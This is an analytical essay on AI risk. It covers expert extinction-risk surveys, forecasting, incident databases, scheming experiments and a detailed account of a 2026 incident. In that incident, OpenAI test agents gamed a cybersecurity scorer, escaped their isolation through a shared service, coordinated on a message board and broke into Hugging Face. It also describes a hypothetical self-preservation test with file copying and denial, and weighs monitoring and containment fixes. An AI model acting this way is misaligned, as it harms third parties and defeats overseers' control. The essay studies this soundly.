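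Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Grace admits that she doesn't know what respondents had in mind, and that some wrote about outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment to include anything that would effectively end humanity's future. But these are very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions of people, or destroy civilisation, and still leave survivors, so an argument for literal extinction must also explain how the survivors would die. A newspaper that reports the survey as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" leaves out the outcomes short of extinction that many respondents may have had in mind.

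The answers are also inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet in 2023 the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high as the median answer to the broader one. Respondents to the latest survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give even odds that every occupation would be automated until 2098. The definitions differ a little, but probably not enough to explain a 56-year gap.

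Low response rates limit what either survey can show. About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 replied. If everyone else would have answered zero, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5%. The vague invitation and the small number of dropouts make that very unlikely, but ruling it out requires assumptions about the 90% who did not reply. Grace, who has an interest in the comparison, reports that the UCL team had a 4% response rate and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. When so few people reply, a difference between 3.4% and 4.5% means very little.

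### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses, which form a reference class. Nobody knows what the reference class for AI is. It could be new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, or species that met a more intelligent competitor, which have often done badly. A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing between comparisons like these, and most of her judgment about the risk goes into that choice.

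Nobody can score the forecasts either. A common method is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, and square it. A good forecaster has a low average over many events. Extinction could happen only once, with nobody left to do the scoring. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 0.1%, and humanity survives:

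(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

(0.001 − 0)² = 0.000001

The second forecaster gets the better score, but she had a 90% chance of getting it even if 10% was the right figure.

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller events. Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reports that Grace and her colleagues found the 2016 survey had predicted AI milestones fairly well. That is a reason to take researchers' views on technical progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on whether governments would lose a struggle with machines.

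The third problem is that experts disagree. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a further group refused to give an estimate because too little is known.

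People put existential risk from AI at 10% so often that the figure can look like a consensus. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. When *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, the median was 10.0%, and their answers varied far less than those of researchers asked the same question. The models had probably learned the number from people who repeat it. Many people may use it just to mean that the outcome is quite likely for something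 so terrible, but that they don't expect it.

Wording can drastically change survey answers. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. She replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is sensible, but it concerns what people meant by their answers, and their beliefs may be no more stable than those answers.

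Grace's main reply is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build more capable systems is betting that the danger is small or manageable, whether or not any official has estimated it. If policymakers refuse to consider estimates, they will rely on guesses that nobody has examined. Grace doesn't claim that the survey's numbers are reliable enough for policymakers to act on the exact figures. She thinks the numbers are often better used as a reason to commission more careful analysis.

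How much precision a government needs depends on the policy. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk, and that the catastrophe would be a loss of L. Comparing expected costs, it is worth taking if the probability p satisfies:

p > C/(f × L)

If we hypothetically value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, L is $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion programme of inspections that removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 80,000. Almost everyone who gives a figure in these surveys would support it. A long halt to AI development that costs $20 trillion and halves the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.5%. Some experts' estimates are well below that and others are far above it, so their disagreement matters a great deal to the decision. One of Hanania's commenters argues that a 2% and a 17% chance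 of extinction call for similar policies. That is true of both these examples, but an official considering the halt would still need to know whether the chance was closer to 0.1% or 2%.

With a loss that large, this calculation can justify almost any expense from a tiny invented probability. The value of f is as much of a guess as p, because nobody has measured how much inspections reduce the risk of extinction, and a badly designed precaution could increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about policies that depend on the exact figure, particularly expensive or coercive ones. Their argument is weaker against precautions that make sense across most of the range or that also prevent documented harms.

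Forecasters can at least explain why they disagree. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave the following figures, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

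| Catastrophe before the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous such machines are and still give very different estimates of the overall risk, because one doubts that anyone will build them soon. The speed of progress is easier to observe than the probability of extinction, and people will know by 2030 which scenario was closer to what happened.

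Optimists and pessimists in the survey both thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected governments to respond by imposing protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The same possibility is behind one of the lower figures in Carlsmith's estimate, and there are historical examples of accidents that led to protections and of accidents that did not. Other differences came partly from how forecasters counted risks. Those who thought AI would play some part in almost any future catastrophe attributed more of the total danger to it than those who treated pandemics or wars as separate risks.

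### What incident databases leave out

Records of actual harm have serious gaps too. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, to which people submit cases, usually with links to news reports. Stanford HAI counted 362 entries for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. AI may well be causing more harm, but the number would also rise if more people used AI, if journalists became more interested in it, or if volunteers submitted more articles. The database can't show whether an average use of AI has become more dangerous, because nobody knows how many uses there were.

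An entry also gives little idea of scale. Someone could record Michigan's thousands of false fraud accusations as a single incident, just like a chatbot insulting one customer. News coverage favours harms that are sudden, visible and easy to explain. The harm from the health care software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was none of these. Patients didn't know they had a score, and the problems of those who missed out on extra nursing looked ordinary. Harms to people in countries with few technology reporters are probably missing from the database too.

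AI incident databases undercount documented harm, sometimes badly, so critics who point to present harms could fairly argue that the situation is worse than the databases show. The lack of an entry for human extinction is a different kind of gap, because no one could read a database after AI had caused it. The entry would be missing however high the risk had been. Its absence is therefore evidence of neither safety nor danger, and the same could be said of any imaginary catastrophe.

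Databases are more useful for events that might come before a disaster. Airlines collect reports of near misses, and an AI equivalent would include cases in which a system got past its restrictions without hurting anybody. Companies see most of these cases in private and have little reason to publish them. As with self-driving cars, investigators would have to show that near misses predict disasters.

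### Misbehaviour in the laboratory

Existential-risk researchers try to produce such warning signs deliberately. Much of this work is about "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Whether an experiment shows scheming depends on its construct validity, which means whether it measures what it is said to measure. The health software lacked construct validity because it used cost to measure illness.

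Take a hypothetical experiment. A tester gives a model a business goal and tells it to achieve that goal at all costs. He then lets it find an email announcing that staff will replace it that evening. The model copies files labelled as its own to another server, and later denies having done so. This looks like a machine trying to survive, but there are duller explanations, and the tester could check each of them:

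| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model is obeying the order to achieve its goal at all costs | Remove the order and see whether it still copies the files |
| It is continuing a familiar science-fiction story | Keep the same opportunity, but make the setting dull and unfamiliar |
| It copies files fairly often for no particular reason | Run the test hundreds of times, with and without the threat of replacement |
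| It denies copying the files because it has lost track of its actions | See whether it reports its harmless actions correctly |

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In the best-known correction, Herbert Terrace, who had run one of these projects, reported in 1979 that recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, showed it largely copying signs its teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues warn that AI researchers could repeat these mistakes. A transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers is memorable, but it is only one example, and a model trained on human writing can easily produce such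 language.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies severe risks from AI, wrote "Lessons from a Chimp". They want research on scheming to continue and become more rigorous. Their criticism of how researchers interpret results doesn't show that models are incapable of scheming. The paper's comparison with apes that failed to learn grammar isn't evidence about language models either.

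Existential-risk researchers could reply that the motive may not matter. If a model deletes a company's backups because it is imitating a film villain, the backups are still gone. They could also argue that rare behaviour can matter because companies run these systems on a huge scale. A model that does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks will do it about 1,000 times in a million tasks. On this view, a single confirmed case shows that the behaviour is possible and needs a safeguard.

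They can also point to events outside contrived experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises what they found. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

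The incident is evidence against the claim that models cross boundaries only when a tester gives them a role in a fictional scenario. The target was a real company, and nobody had asked the agents to attack it. The incident also fits Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access that would help with a narrow goal. It is much weaker evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own, because they were trying to do well on a test and several hundred did not join in.

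The replies therefore support better containment and monitoring more strongly than they support Carlsmith's whole argument. A developer needs to stop an agent from breaking into another company's network, whatever causes it to do so. To predict that future systems will hide their aims for months and then take power, researchers need evidence that a model keeps the same aim in different settings and behaves differently when it expects nobody to be watching. The usual experiment reports one striking result from one scenario, so it can't provide that evidence.

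### What would change people's minds

Existential-risk researchers are right to worry that a system may behave well only because it recognises a test. But if they treat misbehaviour as evidence of danger and also interpret good behaviour as skilled concealment, no experiment could count against their position. They can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk.

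Several results should lower estimates of the risk. Testers could build experiments from records of ordinary work, so that a model has little chance of telling them apart from real use, and find that more capable models misbehave less often. Developers could correct one kind of deception and find that the model also becomes more honest in situations they hadn't trained it on. Interpretability researchers could reliably detect hidden aims that somebody had deliberately planted in models, and then find nothing similar in the models that companies sell. A long period of slow progress would also lower the estimates, if the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey are right about how much the risk depends on the speed of progress.

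Sceptics should be equally specific. Some say they would take the danger seriously if they saw evidence of it, but don't say what evidence they would accept. A significant finding would be that models pursued the same unwanted aim in many settings and concealed it, without being told to, in properly controlled experiments by independent teams. A system in ordinary use that worked around attempts to correct it, and kept doing so after its developers believed they had solved the problem, would be more significant. Repeated failures of this kind at several companies that had tried hard to prevent them would undermine the hope that people will learn from early accidents.

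A large AI accident might do less to resolve the disagreement than both sides expect. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The forecasters most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a faulty program shut down a power grid and at least 50 patients died, the predicted event would have happened, sociologists and safety engineers would have a documented harm to investigate, and existential-risk researchers would probably call it a warning. But it would support their argument only if investigators found that the system had resisted the people trying to turn the power back on.

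## Whether the danger lies in the model or in the system around it

After a serious AI accident, investigators could recommend that the developer correct the model, or that the company using it change the permissions, incentives and supervision that let it do harm. Existential-risk researchers generally treat a model's abilities and goals as the main source of danger, while responsible AI researchers look mainly at how people use the model and who oversees it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly attribute the tension between the two camps to different views about the origins of AI risk.

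Each camp accepts that the other's causes play some part. Carlsmith's argument depends partly on people having incentives to build dangerous systems and failing to correct them, and Critch rated research on accountability as highly as any technical area. The camps disagree mostly about what happens as models improve. A responsible AI researcher would say that a model has no set level of risk until somebody connects it to something, so organisations can control the danger through how they use it. An existential-risk researcher would reply that this control weakens as models get better at finding ways around it, and that beyond some level of ability people will be safe only if the model doesn't try to get around it.

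### What technical lists of safety problems leave out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the technical design had gone wrong. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three problems from that paper with real cases.

One problem, "safe exploration", is how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Raji and Dobbe illustrate it with Uber's crash in Tempe and an earlier one in Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The car's collision warning and automatic braking did not activate. Brown could have taken over at any time, so the car had what technical researchers call safe interruptibility, but he relied too heavily on Autopilot and did not step in. The NTSB found that Tesla's monitoring of drivers' hands on the steering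 wheel did not keep them engaged. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public and should have expected the software to fail. On this view, the accidents happened because the safety measures around the software were inadequate.

They overstate their case at one point, saying that the NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, when the agency listed it only as a contributing factor.

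The next problem is "negative side effects", or damage a system does to things its designers didn't think about. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes know about the damage and accept it. Netflix customers sued over the exposure of their private records in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A technical fix for unexpected side effects would not have helped those customers, because their privacy conflicted with the company's interest in accuracy.

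"Scalable oversight" concerns work that is too expensive or too vaguely defined for people to check often. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that developers should sometimes conclude that machine learning doesn't suit the task.

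These cases show that a list of design faults can miss important causes of accidents. They can't show how often this happens, because Raji and Dobbe chose each case to illustrate a problem. An existential-risk researcher could also point out that none of these systems searched for a way around its safeguards. Dobbe argues more generally, in his 2022 chapter on system safety, that developers cannot make an AI system safe through the design of the model alone. He returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

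### Whether risk needs an operating context

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a model's risk without knowing where and how people will use it. She first distinguishes safety from alignment. An aligned system does what people intend, which engineers would call meeting a requirement, while a safe system avoids harming others. A delivery drone could meet its requirement by reaching every customer on time and still be unsafe because it flies low over a school playground. Khlaaf says that treating alignment and safety as the same has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

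Engineers calculate risk from how likely a hazard is and how severe its results would be, and both depend on the setting. Makers of self-driving cars therefore specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wants developers of other AI systems to define such a domain too, by specifying the task, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could occur, the groups it could discriminate against, and the assets at stake.

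She considers the risk of a general-purpose model "intractable" without such limits, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not flying machines in general. A company that sells a general model for medicine and law should likewise assess each use separately.

This is a good reason to distrust a company that simply calls its model safe. But customers buy general-purpose agents because the agents have no fixed use. The same agent might book a flight and rewrite a company's database, and its developer could assess every such task in advance only by restricting customers to a list of approved tasks. Khlaaf could answer that other industries accept such restrictions.

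Existential-risk researchers test models' abilities as a partial alternative to studying every use, because the tests can show that some dangers are unlikely. But if a model can break into computer networks, its developer still needs to know what it will be connected to and who will monitor it.

A harder objection for Khlaaf to answer is that an agent may leave its assigned context. A storm can push an aircraft outside its limits, but an aircraft doesn't look for ways to exceed them. Khlaaf says that defining a context helps developers understand how a system could escape from it. But listing the limits doesn't enforce them, and a system that keeps probing its limits makes enforcement much harder. OpenAI had this problem in the summer of 2026, during tests meant to measure its models' abilities safely.

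### The break-in at Hugging Face

That spring, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. They could install software through a shared internal service, and from 12 May they used it to leave each other notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

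According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Investigators then found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' access, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

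In ExploitGym, an agent has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow.

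For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct on behalf of METR. Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours agents found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, some having read that it would check how an agent got its answer as well as whether the answer was correct. OpenAI's own version did not check how answers were obtained, so this work did not improve their scores.

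While searching for a way to pass, the agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts models and test data for much of the AI industry. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, and agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

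### Three readings of the incident

A security specialist could explain all this as poor isolation and supervision. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning for much of its other work, but it did not run them on these tests. The leaders who handled the crash in July also did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. An STPA analyst would look for this kind of missing feedback. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

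Someone who starts from Raji and Dobbe's work would probably ask why OpenAI could take this risk with other people's systems. Neither Hugging Face nor the customers whose accounts or applications the agents used on two other services had agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI would learn what its models could do, while outsiders would suffer part of the harm if the tests went wrong. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that it had lost control of an internal service. Raji and Dobbe want many affected groups to help set safety requirements, so that a small group of developers doesn't decide alone.

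OpenAI also limited the outside inquiry by asking METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That excludes the alert on 27 June and the decision not to stop the test. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they were less free to choose their questions than the NTSB was in Tempe, where it examined the company's staffing and the state's lack of rules as well as the crash. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

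An existential-risk researcher would focus on what the agents did with the access they found. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution. Another stopped over similar doubts, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Some stopped their own tasks to gather credentials that could help the whole group, a further sign of instrumental convergence.

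However, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and some that saw the plans refused to take part. One wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but flagged this as an ethical concern, and the reply on the message board rejected the idea. A model whose only aim was to gain power would be unlikely to behave like this.

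These readings emphasise different causes, but they are compatible. A much weaker model in the same environment would have failed to get out, and the same model under closer supervision would probably have been stopped. Because the break-in resulted from the model and its environment in combination, there is no meaningful way to say what share of it was due to the model.

The causes are also hard to separate because OpenAI's earlier engineering faults helped shape the model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the software provided no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. That model had also trained while the message board was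 running. A responsible AI researcher could correctly call this careless engineering, and an existential-risk researcher could correctly call it evidence that developers don't control what their models learn.

The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also had a misspecified objective, but it could only rank patients. The agents in ExploitGym could pursue theirs on outside systems, so permissions matter much more for agents than for software that only produces scores.

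### Which changes would have prevented it

Researchers can test the two camps' views against each other by asking which changes would have stopped the break-in and whether those changes would still work on a more capable system.

| Change | In July 2026 | With a more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tests after the alert on 27 June until staff understand what happened | Would have prevented the attack if staff had then fixed the causes | Works if people notice in time and the system can't resist being stopped |
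| Monitor the agents' written reasoning | Would probably have given more than a day's warning | Fails if the reasoning no longer reveals what the system is doing |
| Use the safeguards that customers' agents have | Would have made an attack much less likely | Uncertain, and they interfere with measuring the model's full abilities |
| Cut the agents off from shared services | Would have closed the route they used | The system may find another route |
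| Stop rewarding agents for getting around restrictions | Might have prevented the attempt | Could work, but developers would struggle to confirm that it had |

The simplest remedy was to halt the tests in June. That required no advance in alignment research, which strongly supports the organisational explanation. OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's records show about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that rate, the agents could take nearly 150 more actions in those 30 minutes. This response time would have been fast enough in July, when the attack lasted for days, but a faster system might complete an attack before staff paused it.

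The warning time in the table is OpenAI's own estimate, and it is probably optimistic. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour, so it knew what to look for. The agents were also easy to monitor, because they said openly in their reasoning when they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Punishing models for writing about cheating might just teach them to cheat without writing about it.

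OpenAI reports that its standard product instructions and software can reduce attempts to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and in July a single agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. The effect could have been larger, since many agents joined only after reading the message board and might have found nothing there to join. But it is risky to rely on a low rate of misbehaviour when thousands of agents are working at once.

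Isolation has a similar limit. OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was secure, but the agents combined flaws nobody had known about. More layers would make an escape harder. A company could also run a model on disconnected machines, but most of what it hopes to sell depends on connecting the model to email, code and customer records. Existential-risk researchers expect commercial pressure to keep widening models' access while the models get better at abusing it. They conclude that better organisation would delay the danger and that developers must eventually give models the right goals.

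A safety engineer could reply that nobody can yet verify a model's goals, so a company that relied on them would be giving up a safeguard it can inspect for one it can't. This argument is persuasive for current systems, but it doesn't show that isolation will be enough for later ones. If a developer can't demonstrate either that it can contain a system or that the system's goals are safe, both arguments imply that the developer shouldn't run the system. In Khlaaf's terms, there would be no operating context in which anyone could show that the system was safe.

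The camps would still disagree about how soon companies will reach that point. They could learn much by testing successive models in the same environment, with the same supervision, and counting the escapes. If escapes became more common as models improved, even when staff responded well to every alert, that would support the existential-risk researchers' view. If nearly all escapes happened at companies that ignored warnings, better management would seem more urgent.

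### Whether an AI system can "want" something

The break-in is difficult to describe without saying that the agents wanted to pass the test. Critics of such language think it hides the people responsible. Dobbe recalls that after the Florida crash, Tesla said that "neither autopilot nor the driver noticed" the white lorry against a bright sky. This wording makes the software sound like a second inattentive driver, and leaves out the engineers who built a system that could not detect the lorry and the managers who sold it.

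OpenAI's account gives critics some support. Agents are the grammatical subject of twelve of the sixteen entries in the timeline published with its summary. The timeline has no entry for 27 June, when staff advised against stopping the test. The summary says that the implications of the message board "were not yet understood", although it then mentions the leaders who did not know about the board. The technical report is franker, but it is 37 pages long and far fewer people will read it.

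People who describe AI systems as having goals usually defend this by saying that it predicts behaviour and doesn't require anyone to believe the system has a mind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that arguments about dangerous AI typically define agency by behaviour. An agent, roughly, is a system that can take a series of actions towards a longer-term goal without human supervision. A thermostat barely qualifies, but a program that spends four days looking for ways past a scorer clearly does, whether or not it has feelings.

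Describing the agents as pursuing goals explains the events of July fairly well. If they were trying to satisfy the scorer as they understood it, one would expect them to keep working after they had the right answer, because they believed the answer alone would not count. One would also expect them to look for a new route when OpenAI closed the old one, which they did within a day or so. An engineer who saw the incident as a malfunction might have repaired the service and considered the problem solved, as OpenAI more or less did. But the description doesn't explain why hundreds of agents with the same kind of task stayed out of the attack, or why a "GO" from another agent was enough to make one abandon its doubts.

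People can also use goal language to make an incident sound harmless. In late July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agent reasoning that OpenAI published a month later shows that at least some agents had identified the attack as possibly unauthorised before continuing. This helps predict what similar models will do when they are prohibited from doing something, even if the words don't correspond to anything like human knowledge.

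Predicting behaviour and assigning responsibility are separate tasks, and people do both with animals. If a dog bites a child who is holding a sandwich, it helps to know that the dog wanted the sandwich, but the owner is still responsible for letting it off the lead. An accident report can likewise describe OpenAI's agents as trying to pass a test, and also state who had the authority to restart that test on 7 July and what they knew when they did.

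## Whether extinction or present harm should come first

Governments, companies and funders usually have to decide which dangers to work on before incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face happen. In the spring of 2023, two open letters started a public dispute over that choice.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate every job, or put human control of civilisation at risk. The first paper they cited in support was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which is about large language models.

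Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they called the risk from "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm already occurring, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The complaint was partly unfair, since the letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. But it ignored the workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and the artists whose work companies had taken.

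The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the second letter that May. The letter was a single sentence, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

People on both sides of this dispute conflate a moral question, about which harm deserves priority, with a causal one, about whether attention to one harm takes attention from another. A person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the other. Someone who thinks extinction matters most might agree that talk of it has reduced the help victims of discrimination receive, and still consider it justified. It is also possible to put discrimination first and think that talk of extinction has not reduced that help.

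### Counting lives

The usual case for putting extinction first compares expected values, which means multiplying the size of each benefit by its probability. Suppose a government can afford one of two projects. Better hospital software would certainly save 1,000 lives. Research on controlling AI would remove a fraction f of the risk of extinction, which has probability p. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the research saves more lives on average when:

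p × f × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000, so p × f > 1/8,000,000

Longtermists hold that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today, so they also count everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. If there would be eight trillion of them, a thousand times the present population, the research can be about a thousand times less effective and still come out ahead:

| Chance of extinction | Share of the risk the research must remove, counting people now alive | Share, counting eight trillion future people |
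|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Impossible | 1 in 8 |

At the probabilities most AI researchers give in surveys, concern for living people is therefore enough. DAIR attributes the focus on hypothetical risks to longtermism, which it calls a dangerous ideology, but a reader can reject longtermism completely and still accept the calculation in the middle column. Counting future people makes a difference when the probability is tiny or the catastrophe is far away. Most adults alive today will have died by 2100. If only two billion of the people now living were still alive when the catastrophe happened, the research would have to remove four times as much of the risk.

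In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) bases his argument mainly on people alive today. His principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100.

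Price suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. He does not say what would count as a flight. It could be the release of one model or a year of the whole industry's work, and these would give very different limits.

Philosophers call the worry that such reasoning can justify almost anything "Pascal's mugging". In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that, however little you believe him, the expected value favours handing it over. Price replies that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because the estimates people give are far from tiny. That reply is only as reliable as those estimates, and it leaves out f, which is just as much of a guess. If Critch is right about most alignment research,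 f could be negative.

Price's principle supports taking extinction seriously more than it supports ranking it first. Price recommends working on both extinction risk and present harm, and says that rules for AI must address both.

### What known victims are owed

Critics of the 2023 letters usually begin by pointing to particular people. DAIR wanted the discussion to include migrants who face automated border surveillance and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

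Comparing extinction and present harm by expected value leaves out an argument about justice. When Michigan's software falsely accused Brian Russell of fraud, the state wronged him and owed him a correction. It could not have excused taking two years to clear him by saying it had spent the money on slightly reducing the chance of extinction, even if the calculation had favoured doing so. An expected-value calculation counts his bankruptcy as a loss, but the total is the same whoever caused it.

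Some philosophers also deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. They compare people's claims individually. In the example of the two projects, each of the 1,000 patients will die without the better software. At the break-even point, the research lowers each living person's chance of being killed by 1 in 8 million. No one else has a claim nearly as strong as a patient's, so on this view the government should save the patients.

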